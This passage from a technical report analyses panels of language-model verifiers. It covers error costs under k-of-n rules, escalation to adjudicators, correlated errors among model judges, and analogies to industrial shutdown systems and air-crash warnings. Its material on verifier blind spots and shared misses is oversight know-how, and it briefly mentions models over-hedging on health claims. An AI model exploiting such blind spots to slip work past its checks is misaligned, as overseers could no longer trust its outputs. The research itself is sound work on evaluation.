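They then had a language model label each translation "yes" (correct), "no" (incorrect) or "?" (uncertain or ambiguous), and propose a replacement if the label was not "yes". Reviewers would first check entries with malformed replies, then those labelled "?", then "no", then "yes". With the best model, Gemma 4 31B, a reviewer would need to check about 20% of the FOLIO entries and 5% of the MALLS entries to make 90% of each collection correct. Checking the original entries in random order would require about 76% of each collection.

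The ranking accounts for only part of this saving, because the model also repairs many translations before anyone reviews them. When the researchers had the model translate every sentence from scratch and then simulated review in random order, the reviewer had to check 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS to reach 90%. As in EviSearch, the simulated reviewer never made a mistake.

A ranked queue is convenient when the review budget is uncertain, because reviewers can stop at any point and will already have seen the most doubtful entries. The "yes" group made up about half of the entries and was more than 97% correct. Whether to accept it without review depends on the costs. In the example at the start of this section, an error rate of 3% would be slightly too high.

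### When the first check lets errors through

*Can You Check That?* (Masood and Nofal, 2026) describes Touchstone, a system for managing computer networks that keeps sensitive data on local machines where possible. Seven small models propose answers, and a simple program checks them for definite errors, such as an address that the user never mentioned. If no answer passes, or if too few of the models support the chosen answer, the system escalates to GPT-5.5 and passes along what the program found.

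Masood and Nofal report a "false-accept rate" for each program, by which they mean the share of the answers it passes that are wrong.

| Task | Wrong among answers passed | Escalated | Accuracy | GPT-5.5 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding contradictory requirements | 0.0% | 16% | 98.6% | 100% |
| Translating requirements into rules | 5.6% | 17% | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| Summarising logs: HDFS | 14.4% | 7% | 91.7% | 98.7% |
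| Summarising logs: OpenSSH | 27.7% | 37% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Summarising logs: Proxifier | 30.0% | 42% | 87.7% | 91.7% |

For the log tasks, a model replaces the variable parts of a log entry with wildcards, and the program checks that the resulting template still fits the original entry. Templates that are too general pass this check easily, so Touchstone has to rely on disagreement between the models to catch them. This worked almost perfectly for OpenSSH, but it required escalating 37% of the entries. For HDFS, the system escalated only 7%, so many wrong templates never reached GPT-5.5.

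Escalation can still work with a weak check, but only if something else identifies the doubtful cases. On TeleQnA, a set of telecommunications questions, no such check was available. Touchstone escalated 16% of the questions and scored 78.2%, hardly better than the best small model alone (78.0%) and well below GPT-5.5 (84.2%).

### Errors that never reach the adjudicator

If every verifier wrongly accepts an output, a disagreement trigger never sends it to the adjudicator, so a better adjudicator cannot correct the error. In EviSearch, 60% of the errors were outside the review queue, many of them in cells that both agents had left empty. Reviewing those cells as well would raise accuracy to 98.0%, but it would mean checking 63.4% of the table. Jain and colleagues' 14 verifiers all missed some of the same invalid comments on student programs, so a disagreement trigger would not have escalated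 those comments either.

Confidence triggers have the same weakness. Li and colleagues tested JEV on pairs in which one answer was written more elaborately. Among the verdicts JEV gave with at least 0.9 confidence, 7.9% were wrong when the worse answer was the more elaborate one, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was. On free-form replies with no reference text, JEV and two GPT models were right only slightly more than half the time, yet their average confidence was above 0.9. JEV's confidence on these replies did not indicate which of its verdicts were wrong, so no threshold would have helped.

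Escalation also fails when the adjudicator makes the same mistake as the first verifier. On JudgeBench, GPT-6 was wrong on 15 of the 75 pairs that JEV got wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) recommends measuring how often the two err together on the labelled cases used to set the threshold.

A developer can look for errors of the first kind by sending the adjudicator a random sample of outputs that all the verifiers accepted. With the costs used earlier, accepting these outputs makes sense only if fewer than 2.5% are bad. To show this with 95% confidence, the adjudicator would have to examine 119 of them and find no bad ones. It would also need to recognise errors that every verifier missed.

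## What false accepts and false rejects cost under each rule

How strict a rule should be depends on how much worse one kind of error is than the other. A false accept in a published proof may take months to undo, while a false reject may require only another attempt. The first section's example of 1,000 outputs, now with five verifiers instead of one, shows how the best rule depends on the relative severity of the two errors.

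### Five verifiers and 1,000 outputs

As before, 100 of the 1,000 outputs are bad, and each verifier accepts 30% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones. If the five verifiers err independently, their votes will on average divide the outputs like this:

| Approvals | Good outputs | Bad outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 696.4 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 183.3 | 2.84 |
| 3 | 19.3 | 13.23 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 30.87 |
| 0 or 1 | 0.03 | 52.82 |

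Each *k*-of-*n* rule draws a line across this table and accepts everything above it.

| Rule | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Cheapest when a false accept costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16.3 | 1.0 | up to 1.5 false rejects |
| Four approvals | 3.1 | 20.3 | 1.5 to 65 false rejects |
| Any-veto | 0.24 | 203.6 | more than 65 false rejects |

The switching points in the last column are calculated from the first table. Moving from majority vote to four approvals rejects the outputs with exactly three approvals, which prevents 13.23 false accepts and adds 19.3 false rejects. This is worthwhile if a false accept is more than 19.3/13.23, or about 1.5, times as bad as a false reject. Moving from four approvals to any-veto prevents only 2.84 more false accepts and adds 183.3 false rejects, so the switching point is 183.3/2.84, or about 65.

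If a false accept is more than about 2,870 times as bad as a false reject, even five approvals aren't enough to justify accepting, and the best policy is to reject everything. If it is less than about a thirtieth as bad, two approvals are enough.

The ranges are wide, so a developer needs only a rough estimate of how much worse a false accept is than a false reject. Knowing that it is between 5 and 50 times as bad is enough to choose the four-approval rule.

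### Reviewing the disputed outputs

With escalation, the stack could accept outputs that all five verifiers approve, reject those that a majority object to, and send the rest to an adjudicator. About 219 outputs would go to review, and 16 of them (7.3%) would be bad, compared with 10% of all outputs.

This happens because an output goes to review only if it receives one or two objections. About 22.5% of good outputs do, but only 16.1% of bad ones, since most bad outputs receive at least three objections and the stack rejects them without review. Review is still useful, because that 16.1% makes up nearly all the bad outputs that a majority vote would have accepted.

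Among disputed outputs, 41% of those with a 3–2 vote to accept are bad, compared with 1.5% of those with a 4–1 vote. The next table shows the total cost of each policy in units of one false reject, assuming that a review costs 0.5 and the adjudicator is always right.

| Policy | False accept costs 1 | False accept costs 20 | False accept costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 17 | 327 | 1,632 |
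| Four approvals | 23 | 82 | 328 |
| Any-veto | 204 | 208 | 228 |
| Review 3–2 votes, accept 4–1 votes | 20 | 79 | 325 |
| Review 3–2 and 4–1 votes | 111 | 115 | 135 |

When a false accept costs 20, reviewing every disputed output costs more than requiring four approvals with no adjudicator, because most of the reviews go to good outputs that only one verifier rejected. Reviewing outputs approved 4–1, instead of accepting them, lowers the total cost only if a false accept costs more than about 66 reviews.

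Adjudicator errors change the last column most. If the adjudicator accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 5% of good ones, as in the previous section's example, the cost of reviewing all the disputes rises from 135 to about 305, which is more than the 228 for any-veto.

### Base rates and larger panels

The switching points are proportional to the ratio of good outputs to bad ones, so they fall quickly as the work gets worse.

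| Base rate | Majority gives way to four approvals | Four approvals give way to any-veto |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16 | 711 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 65 |
| 50% | 0.16 | 7.2 |
| 68.5% | 0.07 | 3.3 |

The last row uses the share of wrong answers in the sample of Aletheia's work on Erdős problems. At that share, any-veto does the least harm of the three rules if a false accept is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a false reject. If only 1% of outputs are wrong, a false accept must be over 700 times as harmful for any-veto to be the best choice.

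Economists worked out the general rule while studying committees. *Are qualified majority rules special?* derived the best majority size from the group's size, its members' ability and the initial bias towards the status quo. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, found the best rule for a more general choice between two options. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, proved that when members err independently, the best rule is always a weighted vote like the one described earlier, with a threshold that also reflects unequal costs. If all members are equally good, this vote becomes a *k*-of-*n* rule.

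Let *c* be the cost of a false accept divided by the cost of a false reject. As before, *a* is each verifier's false-accept rate, *r* its false-reject rate and *b* the base rate. For *n* such verifiers, the best *k* is

[*n* log((1 − *a*)/*r*) + log(*cb*/(1 − *b*))] / log((1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)/(*ar*)),

rounded up to a whole number. If the result is larger than *n*, the stack should reject everything. With five verifiers and *c* = 20, natural logarithms give (13.20 + 0.80)/3.79 = 3.69, so the stack should require four approvals.

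Costs and base rates appear only in the second term, which doesn't grow with the panel. In this example, making false accepts 44 times as costly adds exactly one approval to the formula's value, whether the panel has five verifiers or fifty. As the panel grows, the required share of approvals approaches 70%, which depends only on the verifiers' error rates.

| Verifiers | Approvals required | Bad outputs accepted | Good outputs rejected | Total cost if *c* = 20 |
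|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 45 | 645 |
| 3 | 3 | 2.7 | 128.4 | 182 |
| 5 | 4 | 3.1 | 20.3 | 82 |
| 9 | 7 | 0.43 | 7.5 | 16 |

Any-veto, which accepts only when the verifiers are unanimous, is the best rule for three verifiers but a poor one for nine. Its cost rises from 182 with three verifiers to 208 with five and 333 with nine. The large savings in the table depend on the verifiers erring independently, and the next section examines how far they do.

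### False rejects in long tasks

A false reject can do more harm when an AI agent works through a task in steps that build on each other. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect for an agent that runs several checks on each step. The agent moves on only if all the checks accept, and otherwise redoes the step. If the checks accept a wrong step, the mistake carries through and the whole task fails.

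Suppose that each attempt at a step is wrong with probability *b*, and that *t* independent checks examine it. The expected number of attempts per step is

1 / [(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*)^*t* + *ba*^*t*].

With the usual rates (*b* = 10%, *a* = 30% and *r* = 5%) and five checks, this is 1.44 attempts per step. Without false rejects, it would be 1.11.

Longer tasks need more checks per step, because one false accept at any step ruins the whole task. But every added check gives a correct step another chance to be wrongly rejected. The table shows how many checks per step keep the task's risk of failure below 10%, and how many attempts the agent then makes over the whole task.

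| Steps in the task | Checks per step (*r* = 5%) | Total attempts (*r* = 5%) | Checks per step (*r* = 30%) | Total attempts (*r* = 30%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 3 | 32 |
| 100 | 5 | 144 | 6 | 944 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1,591 | 9 | about 27,500 |

The higher false-reject rate makes the agent do about two and a half times as many attempts on a ten-step task, and 17 times as many on a thousand-step task. Zhao, Guo and colleagues prove that the number of attempts grows faster than the length of the task whenever the false-reject rate stays fixed above zero. For *L* steps, it grows roughly as *L*^1.04 at the lower rate and *L*^1.42 at the higher rate. Stopping at the first objection saves some checks but no attempts, because the agent still has to redo the step.

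These figures assume independent checks with known error rates. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* gives a cautious way to limit false accepts without assuming independence. The chance of at least one false accept in a series of decisions is never more than the sum of the chances at each decision. A 1,000-step task with a 10% limit could therefore allow a 0.01% chance at each step. The per-step limit has to hold whatever happened earlier in the task, and a low average error rate on a fixed test set doesn't guarantee that.

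An agent can also check less often by completing several steps, checking them together and redoing the whole block if the check fails. Frequent checks add more work, but long blocks waste more work when they fail. If a check takes as much work as *v* steps and each step fails with a small probability *e*, the block length that minimizes expected work is roughly √(*v*/*e*).

Zhao, Guo and colleagues tested a more exact version of this formula with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step arithmetic problems, in which the model made an error on about 4.9% of steps. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, checking every 4, 8 or 16 steps respectively required the least total work, as they had predicted. The check was a program that never made mistakes, whereas a verifier that makes false rejects would sometimes discard a whole block of correct work.

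### Shutdown systems in industry

Engineers face a similar choice when they design emergency shutdown systems for chemical plants and oil platforms. A sensor that misses a danger corresponds to a false accept, and a needless shutdown corresponds to a false reject. With one-of-two voting, either of two sensors can trigger a shutdown, as in an any-veto rule. Two-of-two voting requires both sensors to signal danger, and two-of-three voting is a majority vote.

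*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives formulas for both kinds of failure. Suppose each sensor has a 2% chance per year of developing a hidden fault that would make it miss a danger, and engineers test it once a year. Suppose also that each sensor raises a false alarm once every ten years and takes three days to repair, and that 5% of the faults of each kind affect all the sensors at once.

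| Voting | Dangers missed per 10,000 | Needless shutdowns per 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Single sensor | 100 | 100 |
| One-of-two | 6 | 200 |
| Two-of-two | 200 | 5 |
| Two-of-three | 9 | 5 |

Two-of-three voting is nearly as good as the better of the two-sensor systems on each measure. Each sensor rarely fails, so two very rarely fail independently at the same time. Faults that affect all the sensors at once cause more than half of the system's missed dangers.

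Language-model verifiers fail far more often, and majority vote loses much of this advantage. With the error rates used above, a majority vote of three verifiers accepts 21.6% of bad outputs, while an any-veto rule with two accepts 9%. But the majority vote rejects 0.7% of good outputs and the any-veto rule rejects 9.8%, so the choice again depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, describe the trade-off in terms of how many faulty sensors a system can tolerate. If *m* of *n* sensors must signal a shutdown, the system can still shut down when up to *n* − *m* sensors fail to respond, and up to *m* − 1 false alarms won't trigger a shutdown. These two numbers always add up to *n* − 1, so changing *m* improves one at the expense of the other. Only adding a sensor can improve one without worsening the other.

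A needless shutdown loses production, and Lundteigen and Rausand note that stopping and restarting also strains equipment and that restarting a plant can be dangerous. The safety action can also cause harm, as when an airbag inflates during normal driving. IEC 61511, a safety standard for the process industry, therefore requires designers to specify a maximum rate of needless shutdowns for each safety function. A developer could set a similar limit on false rejects when designing a verifier stack.

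### When false alarms lead people to loosen the rule

Frequent needless shutdowns can also make a plant less safe. Ye warns that they undermine operators' trust in a safety function, and that operators may then bypass it, temporarily or permanently.

A strict verifier stack could easily create the same problem, because people who mostly see mistaken rejections have good reason to doubt the next one. In the example with five verifiers, the any-veto rule rejects about 303 outputs, and two-thirds of them are good. If the model improves until only 1% of its outputs are bad, about 96% of the rejections will be wrong, even though the verifiers are no worse.

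Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich prove that if a *k*-of-*n* rule is not the best one available, at least one member could improve the group's results by sometimes voting against their own judgment. Suppose five verifiers use any-veto when a false accept costs 20 times as much as a false reject. If one of them approved everything, the total cost would fall from 208 to 183. A team that silences an oversensitive verifier may therefore be making a sensible correction to a rule that is too strict, though requiring four approvals out of five instead would reduce the cost to 82.

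Loosening a rule is much more dangerous when it removes nearly all protection. In August 1997, Korean Air Flight 801 crashed while approaching Guam's airport, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. Guam's radar system could warn controllers when an aircraft was too low, but staff had switched off the warnings for almost all of the surrounding airspace to stop frequent false alarms. *Guam ARTS-11A MSAW Chronology* (1997), from the files of the US National Transportation Safety Board, traces how this happened.

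Staff prepared the change in March 1993, reportedly as a temporary measure until someone found a better solution. It restricted warnings to a ring between 54 and 55 nautical miles out and took effect in February 1995. An evaluation that July noted the warnings were inhibited, but the next software version, in April 1996, kept the same setting. The system gave no warning about Flight 801. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) restored the function and adjusted it to reduce false alarms, but it still produced about 18 a day.

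According to FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, the main cause was the crew's failure to carry out and monitor the approach properly. The disabled warning was a contributing factor, and FAA's *KAL801 Findings* (2022) also criticises the agency's inadequate quality checks on the warning system. A temporary exception had lasted more than two years, and no one removed it after an evaluation found it.

A developer can also loosen a safeguard by delaying it. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB report, the software held off braking for one second after detecting an emergency so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber added the delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

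The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, so the delay took up most of the remaining time. The operator had been looking down until about a second before the crash. Besides the delay, the software had tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds without correctly predicting her path. By the time it detected the emergency, it could no longer avoid her within its braking limits.

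Even rare bypasses can cancel the benefit of a strict rule. If a false accept does as much harm as 100 false rejects, the errors per 1,000 outputs in the five-verifier example are equivalent to 228 false rejects under the any-veto rule and 328 under the four-approval rule. Accepting everything without checking is equivalent to 10,000. If people bypass the any-veto rule for just over 1% of outputs but never bypass the four-approval rule, the two do equal harm.

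## Do verifiers make the same mistakes?

The previous section's figures assume that the five verifiers err independently. Suppose instead that 10 of the 100 bad outputs have flaws that none of them can detect. Each verifier still accepts 30% of bad outputs, because it accepts those 10 and 20 of the other 90. If errors on the other 90 are independent, the results change as follows:

| Rule | Bad outputs accepted if all errors are independent | Bad outputs accepted if 10 fool every verifier | Cheapest in the second case when a false accept costs |
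|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 16.3 | 16.9 | up to 3.2 false rejects |
| Four approvals | 3.1 | 10.9 | 3.2 to 81 false rejects |
| Any-veto | 0.24 | 10.05 | never |

Majority vote hardly changes, since it already let through many bad outputs. The any-veto rule now accepts about 10 bad outputs instead of 0.24 and still rejects 204 good ones. It is never the best choice, however much worse a false accept is than a false reject, because nearly all the bad outputs that pass the four-approval rule have unanimous approval and so pass the any-veto rule too. If a false accept is more than 81 times as bad as a false reject, it is better to reject everything. Adding more verifiers that miss the same errors can't bring false accepts below 10.

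### The effective number of votes

A common way to summarise shared error is the effective number of votes, which is how many independent verifiers would carry the same information as a correlated panel. For *k* verifiers, it is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

where *r* is the average correlation between two verifiers' errors. The correlation is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the verifiers always err on the same outputs.

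Averaging *k* independent votes divides the variance of a single vote by *k*. If every pair of votes has correlation *r*, averaging divides the variance only by *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*), a formula from survey statistics. As the panel grows, this divisor approaches a ceiling of 1/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, even a thousand verifiers reduce the variance less than two independent ones would.

In the example above, two verifiers accept the same bad output 14.4% of the time, compared with 9% if they were independent. The correlation on bad outputs is therefore (0.144 − 0.3²)/(0.3 × 0.7), or 0.26. On bad outputs, the five verifiers are equivalent to about 2.5 independent votes, and a panel of this kind can't exceed 3.9, however many verifiers it has.

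On good outputs the verifiers' errors are still independent, so the five verifiers count as five effective votes. Pooling good and bad outputs gives a correlation of 0.16 and 3.1 effective votes, which overstates the protection against bad work. A developer mainly worried about false accepts should measure the correlation on bad outputs alone.

The effective number also can't replace the real number in other formulas. An any-veto rule with 2.5 independent verifiers would accept about 5% of bad outputs (0.3^2.5), but the true figure here is 10%. That figure depends on how often all five verifiers accept the same bad output, which the average correlation between pairs doesn't determine.

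### Nine models worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Guneet Kohli of Apple measured the effective number for nine language models from seven developers. For each of 1,000 items, the models read two sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted the most common one as correct.

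The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Five of them would have been equivalent to 1.96 on average, and adding more models with the same correlation could not have raised the number above about 2.6. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On two similar datasets the best member beat the panel, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%, though a developer would need labels to know which member was best.

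To find out how well independent voters would have done, Kohli built a null model, a simulation in which the models keep their error rates but err separately. It works in three steps:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much people disagreed about them.
2. Within each group, measure how often each model gives each answer when a particular label is correct.
3. Draw the nine votes independently at those rates, take the majority, and repeat 10,000 times for each item.

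The simulated panel was right about 94% of the time, 22 percentage points more than the real one. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Difficulty, as measured by human disagreement, explained only about 7% of the shortfall, or 13.5% when the items were sorted into ten groups. The cause matters little to someone who relies on the panel, because voting can't remove an error that every model makes.

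Other ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Weighting the models by accuracy raised the result from 72.0% to 72.2%, and across four datasets the stable methods recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. A method that used the measured correlations recovered 21% on one dataset but did worse than majority vote on another. Kohli did not test CARE, which models the causes of shared errors and beat majority vote in the experiments described earlier, so methods outside the study might recover more than 11%.

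A third of the items came from those on which people disagreed most, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings that differ from the most common human one. But the effective number of votes rose only to 2.67 on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed. It was 1.99 on RewardBench, where the models chose the better of two replies and the correct choice did not depend on a human vote. None of these tasks involves checking a long proof or a program, so the figure of about two votes may not apply to that kind of work.

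### Separate authors, shared errors

Software engineers encountered this problem much earlier. One way to make a critical system more reliable is to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions that students at two universities had written from the same specification. In a million test cases, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

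Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found correlated errors across more than 350 language models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models that shared a developer or an architecture had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they shared neither.

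Choosing the best model from each company may therefore give a less varied panel than it seems. When Kohli kept only the most accurate model from each of the seven families, the effective number was 1.93, compared with the formula's value of about 2.1 for seven models with the full panel's average correlation.

Repeated runs of one model are even less independent. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had models repeatedly choose the better of two replies, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. The correlation between errors across runs was 0.94–0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66–0.71 for MiniMax models. Five runs at a correlation of 0.95 are worth 1.04 independent votes, and five at 0.7 are worth 1.3.

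Yang and colleagues also found a way to predict how accurate a majority of such runs will be. They assume that each item has its own probability of a correct vote, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters *ps* and (1 − *p*)*s*, where *p* is the model's average accuracy and *s* = 1/*r* − 1. When the correlation is high, most items have a probability close to 0 or 1, so the votes on each item nearly always agree. On the instruction-following test LLMBar, this method's typical error was 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for a calculation that assumed independence.

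For five votes that are each right 80% of the time, the method gives:

| Correlation between errors | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.39 | 83% |
| 0.7 | 81% |

Sometimes the shared error is a tendency to hedge. Эксперт's *Можно ли доверять нейросетям в вопросах здоровья* describes a study in which researchers at HSE University in St Petersburg tested models on 108 health claims. The three strongest models gave the same verdict on 90 of them, and 28 of those verdicts were wrong. In 26 of the 28 cases, the models called a claim disputed when medical experts considered it true or false. One such claim was that rosehip tea raises blood sugar. The experts rated it false, but the models hedged because people might add sugar or honey.

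### Eight models as peer reviewers

Reviewing a research paper is closer to the work that people struggle to check. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared human reviews of 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences with reviews by up to eight models from different families. A single model's scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as well as another human's did. But eight models together did only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans, because their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of human reviewers. Together, the eight reviews still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that humans had raised.

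The models' opinions moved closer together during the rebuttal, the discussion and the final decision, but their shared errors remained. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more varied set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity. None made the models' judgments independent while also improving the panel's scores.

The study measures agreement with human reviewers, who also make mistakes. According to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026), the main measure of missed weaknesses gives the models no credit for problems that only they raised. The study also had nine models each make the final decision on papers. All nine disagreed with the conference on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read human reviews. Some of this difference is expected because the conference based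 its decisions on the human reviews.

Evidence on whether AI reviewers agree with each other seems mixed. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared several models' ratings of the same 150 papers. Four models rated 80–99% of the papers at least a weak accept, while two others did so for only 7–17%. The models also ranked the papers differently, with correlations between 0.15 and 0.66. By contrast, the position paper *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that AI reviews of submissions to a 2026 conference agreed too much, both on the same paper and across papers.

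Verifiers can disagree often and still share errors. Suppose a strict verifier accepts 30 of 100 bad outputs, and a lenient one accepts the same 30 plus 30 more. They disagree on 30 bad outputs, and their errors have a correlation of 0.53. But the lenient verifier catches no bad output that the strict one misses, so adding it to an any-veto rule has no benefit.

### Measuring errors that every verifier makes

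Labels that come from the verifiers themselves can hide shared errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models check 600 answers to difficult questions against reference answers, varying the models' instructions and reasoning effort to create 60 verifiers. When at least 90% of the verifiers agreed about an answer, their verdict was taken as the correct label. The researchers settled the other 47 cases by hand. Measured against these labels, the verifiers were right 96.5% of the time. But a mistake shared by at least 90% of them would have been counted as correct, so we can't tell from this figure how often they err together.

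*Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) shows how to estimate a minimum number of shared misses from the cases that only some reviewers find. In its example, three AI reviewers picked promising papers from 1,000 submissions, and human experts confirmed 120 of their choices. Among the confirmed papers that the third reviewer missed, the first alone picked 30, the second alone picked 30, and both picked 6.

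The first reviewer thus found 6 of the 36 papers in this group that the second had found, or one for every five it missed. If the two err independently, the ratio should be the same among the papers the second reviewer missed. The first reviewer found 30 of those, so it should have missed another 150. If the reviewers tend to miss the same papers, the number missed by both is higher. Together the three reviewers therefore found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%.

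The same calculation works for verifiers that look for bad outputs, if someone confirms that the outputs they report are bad. It gives only a minimum, so it doesn't replace the random sample of accepted outputs described earlier.

Errors can also cluster across outputs, which makes a calibration set less informative than the same number of independent outputs. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) reports that rule-based verifiers' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within groups of eight answers to the same mathematics question, so each group carried as much information as 1.7 independent answers. At that rate, 800 labelled answers to 100 questions are equivalent to about 170 answers to different questions.

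One likely reason is that answers to the same question tend to have the same form, so a rule that misreads square roots will misread all the answers that contain them. The correlation was 0.69 for answers containing roots but close to zero for those with percent signs. Xin notes that some questions are harder than others, which would also cause clustering. Labelling answers to more questions, rather than adding verifiers, would make the labelled answers more varied.

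### Votes decided by one ballot

The effective number of votes is an average over all outputs, but changing one verifier affects only some decisions. When seven verifiers decide by majority, changing one vote can flip the decision only if the vote was 4–3. A 5–2 vote would become 4–3 or 6–1, and the majority would stay the same. Under any *k*-of-*n* rule, a verifier's verdict matters only when exactly *k* − 1 of the others accept. Under any-veto, all the others must accept.

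In the example with 10 undetectable flaws, four of the verifiers unanimously accept 10.2 bad outputs. The fifth rejects 70% of all bad outputs but only 1.7% of these.

In *Blind to the Pivotal Vote*, Yang Shu had seven language models judge 3,241 programs by reading them, and used a full set of tests to determine which programs were correct. To see what a different kind of check would add, Shu then replaced one randomly chosen model's verdict with the result of running the first 20% of the tests. The effective number of votes fell only slightly, from 2.61 to 2.57, but accuracy rose from 82.4% to 84.3%. All of this gain came from the 16.2% of programs with a 4–3 vote, where accuracy rose by 11.2 percentage points.

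Letting the tests decide every 4–3 vote raised overall accuracy to 85.6%. But the tests alone were right 87.6% of the time and the best single model 87.2%, so the panel was worthwhile only if the developer had another reason to keep it. Nearly two-thirds of the original panel's errors (370 of 569) were in votes with wider margins than 4–3, so changing one vote could not have corrected them.

These tests could never reject a program labelled correct, because they were part of the full set used to determine the labels. This made them well suited to correcting the panel's errors in close votes, which were mostly false rejects. Other checks may not have this advantage.

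*When Verifiers Vote Backwards under Verdict Substitution* (Shu, 2026) shows that substituting a different model's attempt can also make close votes worse. In the experiments, one model attempted each problem seven times, and each attempt counted as a right or wrong ballot. A different model's attempt then replaced one of the seven.

| Model voting seven times | Model added | Added model's accuracy overall | Its accuracy on 4–3 votes | Change in the panel's accuracy on 4–3 votes |
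|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (mathematics) | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.1% | 86.4% | +24.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (mathematics) | GPT-4o-mini | 63.2% | 54.9% | −11.2 points |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code (programming) | GPT-4.1-mini | 87.0% | 35.7% | −24.5 points |
| Doubao-1.5-lite (programming) | GPT-5.4 | 98.8% | 97.2% | +17.5 points |

GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall as the model it joined, but it was wrong on nine of the 14 votes split 4–3, the only votes it could change. The panel had decided 11 of these correctly and three incorrectly. GPT-4.1-mini was wrong on six of the 11 and on all three of the others, so it could reverse six correct decisions and fix no incorrect ones. Replacing a random ballot can flip a 4–3 vote only if that ballot came from the majority, which happens four times in seven. Accuracy on the close votes therefore changed on average by (4/7) × (0 − 6)/14,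 or −24.5 points.

The same calculation explains the gain in the first row. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right on 31 of the 33 close votes that the panel got wrong, and wrong on six of the 26 that the panel got right. The gain was (4/7) × (31 − 6)/59, or 24.2 points.

Shu limits the negative result in two ways. The 14 close votes in the third row came from only nine programming tasks, so they show that such a collapse can happen but not how common it is. Shu also reanalysed the mathematics experiments by counting the actual answers as votes, so the most common answer won. The loss from adding GPT-4o-mini shrank from 11.2 points to a statistically insignificant 0.9, while the gain from adding DeepSeek-V4-Flash was still 15.0 points. A weak model's wrong answer often matches no other attempt's answer, so it rarely wins.

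Verifiers that can only accept or reject don't have that protection, because every wrong verdict supports the same wrong decision. The original calculation is the relevant one for them, although Shu's data come from attempts to solve problems, not from verdicts on someone else's work.

### Which remedies work?

Using models from different families helps a little. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports a test on 219 proposed changes to open-source software. With a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of critical bugs, while the best setup with one model caught 61.3%. Voting can reduce this benefit. Copilot's cheapest tier publishes a comment only when enough of its four reviewers report the same issue, so it may drop a bug that only one of them finds.

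Whether two models come from the same company is a poor guide to whether they will make the same mistakes. In Kohli's panel, errors had an average correlation of about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three pairs with the most correlated errors were all from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. Removing Gemini raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

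Changing the instructions helped even less. Rewording the prompt or reversing the order of the answer options left Kohli's panel at about 2.2 effective votes, and asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. More substantial changes to how a verifier works might still help, since the modular proof checking described earlier found errors that repeated readings had missed.

Debate between models can greatly improve accuracy, but some of the improvement may come from a weak model deferring to a strong one. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a debate between Qwen3-4B and the much stronger GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% accuracy on LLMBar, up 24.3 points from the first round. GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The researchers also didn't record how often the software failed to read a model's verdict and substituted a default, so they caution against crediting the improvement to the debate.

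Giving verifiers different evidence makes sense, but its effect is harder to isolate. Copilot's two more expensive tiers add a reviewer that can open files outside the proposed change. In one case, another reviewer warned that an app would crash if a product was missing, but a separate file showed that the app already handled this. GitHub estimates that these tiers catch 61% and 67% of issues, versus 57% for the cheapest. The tiers also use different numbers of reviewers, so the extra evidence may explain only part of the gain.

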